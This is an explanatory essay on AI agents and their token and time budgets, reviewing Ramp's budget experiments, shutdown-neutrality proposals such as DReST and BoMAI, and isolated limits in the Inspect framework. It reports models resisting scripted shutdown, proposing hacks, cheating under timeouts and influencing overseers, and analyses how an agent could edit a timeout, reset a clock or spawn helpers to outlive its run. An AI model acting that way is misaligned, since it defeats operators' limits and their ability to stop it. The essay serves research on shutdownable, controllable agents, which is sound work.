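
Newer models generally make better use of a large budget. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best current models in its tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. A tight limit is a bigger loss for models that can use extra tokens to solve more problems.

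### A counter that changed nothing

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending-control software, tested whether a coding agent pays attention to its budget. *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes the experiment, which ran GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The harness was deliberately simple and gave the agent only a command line. Each task came with 50,000 tokens, and if the agent used them all without approval to continue, the run stopped and the task failed.

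Ramp first added to the agent's prompt a live count of tokens used and remaining, with a warning that exceeding the budget meant failure. In more than 14,000 messages from models of several families, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, average spending and the number of turns barely changed.

Next, Ramp told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens. The agent in the worked example would have stopped sooner under this nominally metered charge, but GPT-5.4 didn't change its behaviour.

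Ramp gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns. A request would have needed very few tokens and broken no rule, and it could have saved some tasks. Ramp later found that at least 50 tasks whose runs had reached the limit succeeded with a larger budget. But it doesn't report how many runs with the request tool came close to the limit, so the agent may have had no reason to ask in some of those turns.

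A model can use a number without mentioning it, so the fact that GPT-5.4 didn't mention the counter is only weak evidence that it ignored the counter. Its unchanged spending makes this much more likely. Either way, GPT-5.4 was not looking for every opportunity to improve its result.

### Made to choose at the limit

Ramp then stopped the agent at the limit and made it decide whether to continue. In one version, calling the decision tool without an argument increased the budget, and the agent had to add the word "deny" to end its work. The agent chose to continue 97% of the time. When the prompt presented "approve" and "deny" as equal options, the rate fell to 79%.

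These percentages may overstate how much the agent wanted more budget, because the question was biased toward continuing. The agent had been told to solve the problem, and stopping meant leaving it unsolved. Ramp itself describes denial as a kind of self-sabotage. An agent with no interest in spending money might also continue, since the person who set the task had just offered it the option.

Still, the agent was deciding about its own work, and Ramp found that its reasons were shallow and depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the state of the code. Ramp also cites research suggesting that models judge actions more leniently when they appear to be the model's own.

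### A separate model as approver

To remove that conflict of interest, Ramp gave the decision to a second model. When the coding agent reached its limit, it paused, and the second model received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. It didn't receive the coding agent's assessment of its own progress.

To reward refusing hopeless tasks, Ramp gave an approval 1 point if the task later succeeded and 0 if it failed, and gave a denial half a point either way. Approving therefore scored higher on average only when the probability of success was above 1/2. Of the 100 tasks in the test, half would succeed with more budget and half would fail, so always approving, always denying and tossing a coin would each be right about half the time.

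| Approving model | Accuracy on workspace evidence alone | With wrong advice | With right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

With 100 tasks, chance alone would often move a score by about five points. On the workspace evidence, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 were clearly better than a coin toss. The models struggled to estimate each task's probability of success from the state of the work. When Ramp supplied that probability, every model made the right decision every time, so the arithmetic was not the problem.

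The advice was a short recommendation from "a colleague", and most of the models followed it whether it was right or wrong. A warning that it might be wrong helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 was the exception, partly because in these trials it usually approved extensions regardless of the advice. On one task that would have succeeded, Opus 4.7 denied the extension, reasoning that the odds were even and the colleague had recommended denial. Opus 4.6 approved it because a patch already existed and only had to pass the project's tests.

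When they had only the workspace evidence, the six models each approved between 53% and 59% of the extensions, a slight lean towards spending. These rates combine Ramp's figures for the tasks that were going to fail, where the models correctly denied between 40% and 62% of the extensions, with its figures for the other tasks. They don't support Ramp's statement that four of the six models approved in almost every case.

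Ramp concludes that spending controls should be outside the agent. The company would profit if customers agreed, and it published the experiment itself. It lists robustness checks without giving their results. The conclusion may well be correct, but the approver experiment supports it poorly, since most of the external approvers performed no better than chance and a single sentence of advice could mislead them.

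### When a counter does help

Academic research also finds that search agents take little account of their budgets by default. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limited how many times an agent could search the web and open pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30, and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly with the larger limit, so it usually stopped with most of its budget unused and a wrong answer or none. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped because it concluded that it had found a sufficient answer or was stuck.

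These agents seem to have worked until the task looked finished, and a bigger budget did little to change when that happened. An agent trying to get the best possible result would have kept searching.

But a counter did change the agents' behaviour when Liu and colleagues added one. After each action, their tracker showed the agent how much of each budget it had used and how much remained. The prompt also included a short guide, under which the agent should explore broadly with at least 70% of the budget left and concentrate on one promising query at a time with less than 30% left. With the tracker and a limit of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, about as many as with a limit of 100 and no tracker.

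They repeated the test on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems with the same simple harness that Ramp used, but with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a limit on tool calls instead of tokens. With a limit of 50 calls, the agent solved 36.8% of the problems without the tracker and 55.4% with it, though it used almost the same number of calls on average (46.0 and 45.7). With a limit of 60 calls and no tracker, it solved 53.2%, so the tracker helped more than a 20% larger budget did.

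This seems to conflict with Ramp's finding that a counter made no difference. The disagreement may be due to the model or the guide. Ramp told the agent what would happen if it ran out of budget, but apparently not how to work differently as the budget shrank. The units may also matter, because a tool call always uses up one call, but the number of tokens the next step will need isn't known in advance. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't assume that Ramp's result holds for coding agents in general.

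Even with the tracker, raising the limit from 50 calls to 70 increased the agent's success rate from 55.4% to 70.0%, so an agent that manages its budget well can still have a reason to extend it.

### Expecting to finish

An agent that doesn't expect to run out of budget has no reason to ask for more. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict how much budget they will need. The researchers let five models work on tasks without a budget constraint, then replayed each run to the same model one step at a time and asked how much more budget it would take to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

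The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and warehouse management. On every type of task, each model underestimated the remaining budget more often than it overestimated it. On software repairs, the best model's range contained the true figure only 44% of the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success in more than 70% of cases after 60% of the budget had been used. Their predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

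This could explain much of what Ramp saw. A coding agent that expects to finish soon won't bother to request more tokens, and if it reaches the limit still thinking it is nearly done, it will choose to continue. It could do both without any desire for resources. This is still a guess, because Lin and colleagues asked about recorded runs, not runs in progress, and their models couldn't request more budget.

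The predictions were still good enough to be useful. Stopping each run the first time the model declared it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Unaware of the limit, or eager to continue?

Ramp's results may mean that agents don't treat a budget as an obstacle until it stops them. The lack of requests for more budget is consistent with this, as is the fact that Gemini ran 14 searches whether the limit was 30 or 100. If so, an agent under a hard cutoff may have a reason to extend it but never act on that reason, because it doesn't consider the cutoff when planning.

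Three findings count against another reading, that agents favour continuing whenever someone asks, although the 97% and 79% fit it. The approving models, which earned half a point for stopping a run, approved little more than half of the extensions. In the replayed runs, the models declared between 37% and 58% of the failing runs impossible at some point, although nothing depended on their answer. And a small change in the wording of the choice cut the coding agent's approvals by 18 percentage points, which should not have happened if it firmly preferred continuing.

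The readings are compatible. The agent may ignore its budget while it works, then choose to continue when it reaches the limit because only that answer lets it complete its instructions. This probably best explains GPT-5.4's behaviour, though the evidence is thin. A better test would give the agent the same choice halfway through its budget, when stopping is clearly premature. It could also offer the agent some credit for abandoning a hopeless task, as Ramp did for the approvers. If the agent still continued on hopeless tasks, that would suggest it prefers to continue.

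Ramp's agent did not tamper under either reading, because its operator offered and granted the extra tokens. None of these studies was designed to test whether an agent would change its meter, limit or enforcer without permission.

For the same reason, the lack of requests is poor evidence that the agent would leave a timeout alone if it could change it. Other researchers have seen models interfere with a scripted shutdown to finish a task, so an agent that ignores a counter may still interfere with whatever ends its run.

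### Why ignoring a counter is not restraint

An agent shows restraint if it recognises that more budget would help and sees a way to get it without permission, but doesn't take it. Ramp's agent showed no sign of recognising that more budget would help. Ramp suggests this is because training has never rewarded models for being economical or taught them what a token costs. If so, a different kind of training would probably end the indifference.

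Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on tasks that usually take 60,000 tokens, but limits it to 50,000 and rewards only finished work. Most attempts will fail because of the limit. Training will strengthen whatever separates the few successes from the failures, such as shorter reasoning or closer attention to the counter. If the agent can request more tokens, training will strengthen that behaviour. It will also strengthen editing the limit if the agent can do so, just as it favoured programs that hid their work from a timer.

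Even if the agent couldn't edit the limit during training, it would learn that its reward depends on finishing before the counter runs out. An agent trained this way might respond quite differently from GPT-5.4 to a timeout it could edit, and Ramp's experiment can't show how.

Budget awareness also seems fairly easy to add. Liu and colleagues added it with a few lines of text. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on worked examples from the box-pushing puzzles, which raised its accuracy at predicting whether it would finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Teaching it to estimate the remaining tokens was harder. After further reinforcement learning, its estimated ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely. The model either declared every task impossible or gamed the reward with badly formatted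 answers.

Developers have good reasons to train for this, since an agent that knows when it is running out of budget can save money, drop hopeless tasks and ask for help in time. But the agent would also know when the limit was about to make it fail the task, which is when it would gain most from changing the limit.

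## Can an agent be built that has no reason to extend its budget?

An agent that watches its budget and wants the best possible result gains most by moving the limit just before it would be stopped. A designer could respond by changing what the agent maximises, so that extra time is worth nothing to it. Having the agent plan with its current reward function doesn't achieve this, because the limit is part of the world, not the function. Researchers have proposed several other changes, mostly to prevent agents from resisting shutdown or causing side effects. A hard cutoff is a scheduled shutdown, so it is a fair test of these proposals. In the worked example, the agent's work has a quality of 75 when the cutoff stops it after two hours, and would reach 93.75 if the agent moved the cutoff to four hours. A successful proposal would give the agent no reason to seek the extra 18.75 points.

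### A horizon inside the objective

The most direct change is to write the deadline into the objective, so that the agent maximises the quality of its work as it stands at step m. It could still edit its timeout and carry on, but nothing it did after step m would count towards the objective.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent on this principle and called it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It works in episodes of m steps. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. At step j, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

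rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

where r is the reward at each step and the numbering starts at 0. Rewards from later episodes aren't in the sum.

The computer and the operator share a sealed room. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the rewards it was trying to maximise. Cohen and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions for it. They also prove that, with suitable settings, it will probably come to plan with a model of the world in which it has no reason to interfere outside the room.

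The second proof had to account for the fact that, if nobody has ever altered the computer's memory, BoMAI can't learn from experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number the computer stores. If it modelled its reward as the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process that later changed that number. Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory, assuming that it takes more memory to model the outside world during an episode than to model the room alone. They conclude more generally that a causal influence diagram with no path to tampering doesn't guarantee that an agent won't try it, because the agent acts on its own model of the world.

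Whether a horizon removes an agent's incentive to extend a hard cutoff depends on how the agent counts steps to m. BoMAI's own program counts each round of action, reply and reward as one step, so slowing a clock wouldn't fit another round in before step m. BoMAI could gain by corrupting the counter, but the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Now suppose the objective counts all work done before a clock shows two hours, and the agent can set that clock back by forty minutes. If it does, it can work for two hours and forty minutes before the clock shows two hours, and the quality will be 84.3 instead of 75. The agent no longer has a reason to edit the limit, but it has a reason to set the clock back.

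An objective could instead refer to two *actual* hours, as judged by the agent's own beliefs about how long it has worked. This applies Hibbard's proposal, which did nothing for a plain hard cutoff. It helps here, if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs, because the elapsed time now affects the score.

BoMAI may have a small version of the clock problem too. Cohen and colleagues put a time limit on each episode so that it can't last forever. If that limit expired before step m and the remaining steps earned no reward, as happens when the door opens, BoMAI would gain by slowing the clock. The sealed room wouldn't remove this incentive, because the argument for the room concerns only the world outside it.

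Counting steps also leaves other resources unlimited. A coding agent with 100 steps can use one of them to start a command that runs all night, or to rent fifty machines. A designer who wants to limit time or money needs separate limits for them.

An agent that doesn't care what happens after step m may also leave problems behind. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated hopping robot whose task was to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. When the robot could see the time remaining, it learned to leap forward at the end and fall over. A coding agent might similarly produce a program that scores well at step m but is impossible to maintain, although its operator presumably wants to use the program afterwards.

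The evidence for BoMAI is purely theoretical. The agent has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still calls BoMAI impractical. In 2022, D. A. Dalrymple suggested the related idea of giving an agent a time-bounded utility function, so that it prefers to shut down after a certain period. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other proposals for agents that accept shutdown. Dalrymple's is not among the three it names as having experimental support.

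### Preferences only between runs of the same length

One of the three is an idea of Elliott Thornley's, which Cullen and colleagues developed further. The agent compares runs of the same length with each other, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, state the condition in two parts:

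- The agent has a preference between many pairs of runs that end after the same length of time.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of runs that end after different lengths of time.

Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. So an agent that meets the condition picks a run length at random, then does the best it can within that length.

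The experiments use gridworlds in which an agent collects coins before the run ends and can press a button that delays the end. On one of Cullen and colleagues' boards, the run lasts two steps, long enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button, which the agent does by stepping on it, adds a third step, long enough to reach a coin worth 4. The button works much like a timeout that the agent can edit, and an agent that simply wants the most valuable coins will always press it.

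To train an agent without this preference, Thornley and colleagues invented a reward function called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same board many times in a row but can't remember the earlier rounds. In round i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value of coins collected ÷ highest value available in a run of that length)

Here k is the number of lengths the agent can choose from, a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length as in the current round, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

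The division removes the advantage of the longer run, since a coin worth 2 in the short run and one worth 4 in the long run both count as 1. The factor in front lowers the reward for repeating the same length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third round, another long run earns 0.9¹ = 0.9, while a short run earns 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't remember what it chose last time, so it has to randomise. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward chooses each length equally often on average and collects as much as it can in whichever length it chooses.

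Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 others with unfamiliar designs. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length was, from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for an even split between two. PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms.

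| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were far from perfectly neutral. An agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality. The researchers were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents, which had done better on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting those boards too closely. The A2C result is also encouraging because A2C learned to resist shutdown in an earlier gridworld experiment, which Thornley and colleagues cite.

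### Half the timeouts

On the coin boards, a perfectly neutral agent presses the delay button half the time. An agent that treated its timeouts the same way would edit half of them, which no operator would accept.

Thornley and colleagues do not train agents to avoid the button altogether, because an agent that always avoided it would prefer shorter runs. A more capable agent with that preference might try to bring about its own shutdown, for instance by misbehaving on purpose.

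Same-length preferences are expected to help when the agent is uncertain how long its run will last and has to give something up to influence the length. Thornley has proved that these preferences, together with some other conditions, imply a rule for such cases. The agent works out how well each option would do at each possible length, adds up the results without weighting them by each length's probability, and takes the option with the highest total.

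In the worked example, the run will last either two or four hours. If the agent leaves the timeout alone, there is a 1% chance that the enforcer fails and the run lasts four hours. Editing the timeout takes six minutes of working time and raises the chance of a four-hour run to 90%.

| Choice | Quality if the run lasts 2 hours | Quality if it lasts 4 hours | Total | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
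| Leave the timeout alone | 75.0 | 93.75 | 168.8 | 75.2 |
| Edit the timeout | 73.2 | 93.3 | 166.5 | 91.3 |

An agent that maximises expected quality edits the timeout, but an agent that is neutral about how long its run lasts leaves it alone, because losing six minutes to the edit would make the work slightly worse at any given run length.

This is the right behaviour, but it depends on those six minutes. Changing a number in a file may take an agent one command out of several hundred. As the effort needed to change the timeout approaches zero, so does the agent's reason to leave it alone. A trained agent that follows the rule only roughly may not respond to such a small difference.

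Experiments on language models give some support to this worry. Cullen and colleagues turned the coin boards into multiple-choice questions and trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer them. On 1,000 test questions, the model trained with an ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model did so 436 times, and otherwise took the smaller coin without pressing the button. In a separate test, the models could influence an overseer, reducing human oversight and raising their expected reward. The ordinary model did this 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%.

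*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later LessWrong post by the same researchers, reports tests of two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each of 500 questions, a model could accept a lower score for every run length in exchange for a higher chance of a longer run, as in the table above. This trade always raised its expected score. DReST training lowered Qwen's average probability of making the trade from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. When influencing the length did not lower the score, Qwen was close to indifferent about doing so. The training went too far with Llama, which became reluctant to influence the length even when this improved its score for every length.

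Qwen's near-indifference is the more worrying result for a timeout that can be edited with one command. But in all of these tests, the researchers only measured the probability that each model gave to each labelled answer. No model was working as an agent, with a real file to edit or two hours of unfinished work to lose. Cullen and colleagues list Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks with time limits, among the places where they would like to test DReST next.

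An agent could also respect the limit on its own run but start another process to continue the work afterwards. A defender of the proposal concedes in a comment on the LessWrong post that same-length preferences don't rule this out, since the agent would start a helper if doing so looked worthwhile for every possible length of run. The commenter argues, however, that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide them. That would make the helper easier to find and stop, but the operator would still have to pay for whatever it had already used.

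### Is neutrality worth its price?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that same-length preferences make agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, that in both cases he would rather have kept his money, and that he therefore shouldn't pay. The tax dodger forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each possible length but ignores its own influence on the length. Even with a thousand coins beyond the delay button, it would press the button only half the time, so there is no upper limit on what it might lose.

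Cullen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word. They chose it because an agent that maximised the total value of its coins would always choose the longer run, the preference they want to avoid. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents would be useful in the ordinary sense, since they would act like people who are certain that they can't affect when they will die, and such people could still get a lot done. Cullen and colleagues leave testing this claim experimentally to future work.

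Thorstad's objection is weaker for time limits than for agents in general, because an operator who sets a two-hour limit has decided to give up whatever the agent could achieve in the third hour. Neutrality could do more damage by making the agent careless about ending its run too soon. Suppose a command would improve the work at every possible length but has a 30% chance of crashing the machine. The agent should run it under Thornley's rule, which ignores how likely each length is. The agent would also have no reason to use tokens to ask for an extension, even if its operator would gladly grant one.

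Thorstad also doubts that such a drastic remedy is necessary. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told. An agent might similarly prefer four hours to two, yet prefer to stop after two if told to. Whether the remedy is needed then depends on whether agents respond to such requests.

A study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues comes close to testing this for hard cutoffs. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through they were told that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models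 by explaining how to comply.

Thorstad points out that nothing serious was at stake in this study, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown to cause a catastrophe. The low stakes make the study more relevant to budgets, since an agent that edits a timeout is probably also just trying to finish its task. The results suggest that a clear instruction is an easy and effective safeguard with most models. But an operator can't rely on it completely. Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs even when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. And o3, which nearly always complied in this study, had proposed hacks in most of METR's trials when asked not to cheat.

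### Aiming for good enough

A designer could also cap the score, so that any work above a certain quality earns full marks. If the threshold is 70, the agent in the worked example reaches it after about an hour and 44 minutes, and then has no reason to extend its two-hour budget.

If the threshold is 76, the agent needs about three and a half minutes more than the limit allows. As in any pass-or-fail task, those minutes decide whether it gets full marks or nothing. Without the threshold, they would have added about one point. So a threshold makes most runs safer but a near miss more dangerous. The designer has to know roughly how fast the agent works in order to set the threshold and the limit together.

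A game in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* shows how much an agent could gain from an extension. The agent's car is in a queue, nine places from the exit, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the run. With only nine steps left, the car has to move forward at every step, so even an agent that always overtakes has only a 13% chance of reaching the exit. With forty steps left, it could stay in the queue and have a chance of over 99.9%. The agent in the game couldn't change its time limit. If it could, an extension would improve its chance of reaching the exit more than any driving strategy, and it could avoid the risk of a collision.

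Thresholds have a further problem when the agent can't be sure it has reached them. Suppose that after two hours the agent is 90% confident that its program is good enough, and that each further hour of testing would halve its doubt. Its confidence would be 95% after three hours and 97.5% after four. If the agent maximises the probability of success, more time always helps a little, as it did with the original quality curve. It has less to gain, because extra testing can add at most 10 percentage points, but it will still tamper if it expects to lose less than that by tampering.

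The designer could require only a 95% chance of success, so that the agent would accept any plan that met this standard. If an honest plan met it, the agent would have no reason to tamper, but also no reason to prefer the honest plan to one that began by deleting the timeout. If the time limit was too tight for any honest plan to meet the standard, only plans that involved tampering would be left.

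The student experiment on sorting programs roughly fits this pattern, since the models cheated only when no honest program could meet the time limit.

Liu and colleagues' search agents already behaved somewhat like agents with a threshold, in that they tended to stop early with a wrong answer or none. An agent that judges its own work badly will stop too early under a threshold, and its operator will be tempted to raise the threshold until the agent starts running out of time.

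### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty for actions that greatly change what the agent is able to do. They were thinking of cases such as a factory robot with a mistaken reward function, which might break expensive equipment before anyone could correct it. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing for that step. Its reward becomes

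ordinary reward − λ × (total change across the extra goals ÷ total it could achieve after doing nothing)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty counts increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to achieve various goals. Turner and colleagues included increases to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. A robot that hides to avoid being switched off can still achieve many goals that it could not achieve once off, and a penalty on decreases alone would allow this. The same reasoning applies to a time limit. More time helps with almost any goal, which is why Omohundro expected agents to want it and why an extension should produce a large penalty.

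The test board Correction closely resembles a hard cutoff. The run ends unless the agent disables an off-switch within the first two steps. The agent can't reach its goal in that time, so it can complete its task only by disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues count leaving the switch alone as the better outcome.

The simplest version of their agent failed this test because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose one of the extra goals is to stay switched on. Each step switched on earns 1 point, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a point by 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it can get all 250. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second and get 249. The agent therefore calculates that disabling the switch immediately changes what it can achieve by only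 1 point, even though it would have lost nearly all 250 points by leaving the switch alone at both steps.

Turner and colleagues solve this by having the agent look further ahead with a model of the environment. The agent compares what happens if it disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps with what happens if it does nothing from the start. In the second case it ends up switched off, so disabling the switch now produces a large penalty. The planning agents in their experiments looked nine steps ahead.

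Looking nine steps ahead would not be enough for most time limits. A coding agent could edit its timeout in the first five minutes of a two-hour run, hundreds of steps before the edit made any difference. It could also make the edit later, at any point before the limit, so a short look-ahead would again show almost no change. To detect the effect, the agent would have to predict its situation beyond the original limit, which is easy on a small board with a perfect model but much harder on a real computer.

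The penalty can also discourage an agent from finishing its work. On most of the boards, reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can't achieve any of its extra goals. The penalty for finishing is then λ, which leaves a reward of 1 − λ. With the standard setting of 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing, but if λ is above 1, it never finishes. A designer who raised λ to discourage timeout edits might end up with an agent that won't submit its work. An agent with this penalty would also be reluctant to ask for an extension, since being granted one would increase what it could achieve as much as taking one itself.

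For each extra goal, Turner and colleagues' simplest agents learned a table with the value of each action in each position on a small board. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects on one of the boards. A language-model agent can type any command, so its designers would first need a way to estimate how much each command changes what the agent can achieve.

### Hiding the clock

Hiding the clock from the agent would at most prevent last-minute changes to the timeout. It also makes the agent worse at its task, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* shows with a simple game called the Last Moment problem.

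The game has two positions, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point at every further step. In a game of ten steps, the best plan is to wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth, which earns 1 point. Jumping immediately earns 1 point and then loses 9. An agent that can't tell the first step from the tenth can't time its jump, so its best plan is to stay in A and earn nothing. Many real tasks have a similar last moment, such as the point when a coding agent should stop experimenting and save a working version.

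The paper also compares agents that can see the remaining time with agents that can't, on 19 simulated control tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. The agents that could see the time performed significantly better, and their training was more stable. When distant rewards counted as much as immediate ones in training, the agents that couldn't see the time often failed to learn at all.

Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that language-model agents can also perform worse without a budget tracker. With a limit of 50 tool calls, removing the tracker to prevent tampering would have reduced the agent's successes on software problems by about a third. The loss will vary, since GPT-5.4 seemed to ignore its counter in Ramp's test.

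Hiding the time would also be difficult. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the limit is always the same, an agent can work out how much time is left by measuring how much has passed. A language model can count the steps in its own transcript, and an agent with a command line can ask the operating system for the time. If the timeout is in a file the agent can read, it can find the limit there too.

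## Can the meter be put out of the agent's reach?

An operator can let an agent read its meter without letting it change the meter, the limit or the enforcer. This prevents tampering without changing the agent's motive. The AI Scientist's timeout was apparently in the file that the system had to edit, so moving the timeout to another program would have been a simple version of this remedy.

### Limits outside the sandbox

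Inspect follows this design. An evaluation program calls the model, keeps the counts and sends the model's commands to run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment separate from that program. The evaluation program also holds the limits, so even an agent with full control of its sandbox has no timeout there to edit. UK AISI states that only code in the evaluation program can use the command that suspends the working-time limit. The separation is weaker for agents built as software libraries that run inside the evaluation program.

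| Limit | What it measures | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | All time since the start | Continuously, stopping the run at its next interruptible point |
| Working time | Clock time minus recognised waits | Periodically, such as when the program calls the model |
| Tokens | All tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted mix | At each model call |
| Turns | Replies generated by the model | After each reply |
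| Cost | Token use multiplied by the tester's price list | At each model call |

A check between model calls can't interrupt a call in progress, so a run may exceed its token limit by about one call. Inspect has a separate limit on the tokens a single call may produce. Testers can also set a time limit for each command, so that one stuck command can't use up all the time. One example in the guide allows three minutes per command within a fifteen-minute run.

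The cost meter depends on prices that the tester enters, so an outdated list would give a wrong cost even if the token count were right. Inspect also doesn't count model calls made by its own monitoring tools toward the limit, so the reported cost can exceed the limit even when the agent stays within it.

When a run reaches a limit, Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced, "nearly always as 'incorrect'" according to the guide. Such a test is close to pass-or-fail, and a few more minutes can determine the whole score, so the agent may have a strong reason to change a limit it is able to modify.

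### An accurate meter of the wrong quantity

Isolating a meter can't stop an agent from gaming it if it accurately measures the wrong quantity. Inspect's working-time limit doesn't count delays that aren't the agent's fault, such as waiting for a person to approve a command. But the agent's background processes can keep running during those waits, which is why UK AISI advises a clock limit as well. With the guide's example limits of ten minutes of working time and thirty of clock time, an agent that uses both in full gets twenty uncounted minutes, which can allow a lot of computing if several processes run at once.

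Token limits can measure the wrong quantity too. Inspect lets a tester count each input token as 0.1 and each output token as 1. In the guide's example price list, one model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so input costs a fifth as much as output. A run that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $3, ignoring discounts for repeated input. The weighted count would be 200,000, and that many output tokens would cost $2. An agent trying to get the most from this budget would read more and write less than its operator would want.

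In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) measured a larger mismatch. Some popular agent frameworks limit the number of turns or repeated steps, and developers sometimes rely on this to control spending. Khan ran an agent stuck in a retry loop on several frameworks, with a spending cap of $0.0054. On frameworks that only counted steps, the agent spent up to 1,395% of the cap, because the cost of a step depends on how much the model writes. The agent wasn't gaming the limit, but one trying to get more resources could have used the same gap.

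### How budgets fail without tampering

Khan also catalogued budget overruns in ordinary use. He searched the fault reports of 21 popular open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". He kept 110 reports from 2023 to 2026, of which 63 described confirmed overruns. Most of the rest were requests for new budget features or acknowledgements by developers that one was missing or broken.

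Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't properly see | 22 |
| Growing amounts of text sent to the model | 13 |
| Growing amounts of stored data | 13 |
| No suitable budget feature | 12 |
| Work passed to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media that raised costs | 6 |

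These counts are rough. A second person independently sorted the reports and agreed with Khan only moderately about the causes (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more closely about whether a report described a fault or requested a feature. Khan selected projects partly because they had budget problems, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. The largest reported loss was about $2,150 for a single user. Developers often fixed faults within days, but Khan found no case in which they prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it.

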